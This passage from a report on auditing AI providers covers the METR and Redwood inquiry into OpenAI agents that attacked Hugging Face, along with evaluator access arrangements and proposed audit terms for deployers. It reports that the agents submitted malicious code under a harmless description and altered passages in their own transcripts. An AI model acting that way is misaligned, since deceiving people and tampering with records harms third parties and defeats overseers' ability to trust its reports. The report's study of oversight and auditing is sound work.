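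The investigators then tested whether their set of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95 per cent of the messages, although many transcripts lacked small pieces. The agents had altered passages in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, but the alterations the investigators found were small and easy to spot.

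An auditor working for the insurer could use the tracing method by drawing 100 of the insurer's saved request identifiers at random and looking for each one in the provider's log. If 3 per cent of the insurer's requests were missing from the log, the auditor would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding all 100. The check takes an afternoon, and the provider doesn't have to show the insurer anything.

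The weakest part of the inquiry was how it analysed the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. They could only spot-check its output of well over a thousand pages, and they expect it made errors they didn't catch. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The model that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second model wrote that the first might have overstated the problem.

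In *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported that the investigators warned this dependence could weaken the inquiry. Another concern is that Sol had taken part in the attack it was analysing. Nothing suggests that it shielded other agents on purpose, but a model from another company would have been a useful check.

### Was it independent?

Some critics refused to call the inquiry independent. OpenAI set the inquiry's limits, and could redact any non-public information and comment on drafts. It could also decline to invite METR next time. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly rather than put their names to an inquiry with such limits.

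Wijk and colleagues concede that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their conclusions, and they describe OpenAI as forthcoming. It gave them a wider range of data when they asked, and let them use its model at ten times the original rate.

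The redactions seem a smaller problem than the critics suggest. The private version of the report had over a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The investigators could also state publicly whether anything important to their conclusions was missing, and they said nothing was, except in the places they marked.

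The dependence on OpenAI's goodwill is harder to dismiss, since the investigators say it influenced them and readers can't tell where it did. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was under no obligation to publish so much or to let the researchers in. A provider with something worse to hide could have refused. The inquiry also falls short of Brundage's lowest level, because it lasted days instead of weeks and the investigators couldn't query the main model. But it went deeper than many audits would, since the investigators read the agents' unedited reasoning.

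### Evaluators inside the companies

METR had described a fuller kind of inquiry on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. It wants companies to keep a systematic record of misbehaviour by their agents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst cases. Its researchers had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in a report that May. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators need to be able to:

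- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts and interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents
- ideally, retrain the model without parts of that data, to see which parts caused the behaviour

Such an inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts. The OpenAI inquiry was of this narrower kind and did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. A deployer deciding whether to keep using a provider's agents would want answers to all three questions.

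Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI did in August. In September 2026 it committed to stronger outside assessment, and in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) it announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially.

Two METR reviews of the same Anthropic risk report, published 16 days apart, show how much the terms of a review matter. Under an older arrangement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read only the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it did neither. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also had extensive non-public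 data. Anthropic could still redact that data, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Giving an investigator more access doesn't necessarily let readers see more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep information from rival developers. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to rely on its judgement.

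OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, couldn't have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it is right about that incident because the main model was internal and never went on sale. Deployers also need outsiders to look at what happens after release. Anthropic's routing error began months after its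 staff had finished evaluating Sonnet 4, so an evaluator embedded with the training team would probably not have seen it.

Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, doubts that anyone can yet audit the larger risks properly. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore wants the evidence published so that other researchers can debate it and nobody has to rely on an auditor's private judgement.

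This is persuasive for loss of control but much less so for ordinary faults. "Server group 7 handled 412 of your requests between 5 and 29 August" is a standard claim that any competent auditor with the routing log could confirm. Deployers can ask for that kind of evidence without waiting for a science of AI risk.

### The promise to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They made the promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments they signed in September. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors will start work before they have those standards to audit against.

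Anthropic's description of the pledge mentions "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could keep the pledge by hiring an accounting firm to check whether it follows its own safety policy, or by having METR study what its models do. Agreeing to hire an auditor doesn't commit a company to publishing the findings or having its serving systems examined. An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, but it doesn't commit them to either of these things. Customers that want a report on faults will therefore have to ask for one.

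### What the customer receives

A deployer learns little from an outside audit if it sees only a logo on a web page. Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement can usually read the full SOC 2 report, and they should, because a section near the back lists the exceptions the auditor found. An ISO certificate is a page or two long, and the company normally doesn't share the audit findings behind it.

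In July, OpenAI promised a review with "external advisors", Fortune reported, but in August it mentioned only that CrowdStrike had validated "key findings", without listing them. OpenAI could show whether the finding about customers' data was among them by providing a one-page letter from CrowdStrike listing the findings it validated and the records it used.

The table matches each kind of evidence to the five questions that a deployer asks after a failure.

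| Evidence | What the outsider examined | What a customer gets | Which questions it can help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether chosen controls worked over several months | Full report, normally in confidence | Would we find out next time? |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages its AI work | Certificate | Would we find out next time? Only weakly |
| CrowdStrike's review for OpenAI | "Key findings" that OpenAI didn't specify | A mention in OpenAI's report | Did it affect us? Only if that finding was included |
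| METR and Redwood's inquiry | The agents' behaviour, mostly in one week | Public report of 91 pages, with redactions | What was the cause? In part |
| An audit of one serving fault | Routing records, change log and repair | Whatever the contract provides | Did it affect us, which requests, what was the cause, and is the fix in place? |

The insurer needs the last row, which is the only one with no public example from Anthropic or OpenAI.

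### Terms for a credible report

The following terms determine how far a deployer can rely on such an audit, whoever commissions it. The insurer can put them in a contract or use them to judge a report the provider has already commissioned.

1. Scope. The questions should include whether customers were affected and whether the repair works on every host. The auditor should be able to follow the evidence outside the agreed dates, and the report should list whatever the provider ruled out.
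2. Access. The auditor should be able to search the logs directly and question the engineers who made the change. The provider should preserve the faulty configuration, or the model involved, until the auditor has finished. OpenAI had good safety reasons to lock its model away, but supervised access would have let the investigators try to reproduce what it did.
3. Selection of data. If the provider chooses the records, the auditor should describe how it chose them and test whether they are complete, for example by tracing a random sample that somebody else holds.
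4. Payment. A fee from the provider is normal in auditing and doesn't ruin a report, but the report should disclose it, along with free credits and any other business between the two. The fee shouldn't depend on the result.
5. Redaction. The provider may remove trade secrets, other customers' data and details that would help an attacker. It shouldn't be able to remove a conclusion, and the auditor should be free to say where something is missing and whether it matters.
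6. Publication. The auditor should have the right to publish by a fixed date, without a veto, after giving the provider a chance to correct errors. Affected customers should get a version that they can show to their own regulators and quote to the people they serve.

The fourth term could be expensive. The API credits alone for the OpenAI inquiry would have cost about 36 times what the insurer pays its provider in a year. An audit of a routing fault should cost far less, because the auditor would search a log instead of reading a thousand agents' reasoning, but one small customer still couldn't afford it. EU rules allow financial firms to pool their audits of a shared supplier, and customers elsewhere could agree to do the same. The auditor would examine the fault once and send each customer a list of its affected requests.
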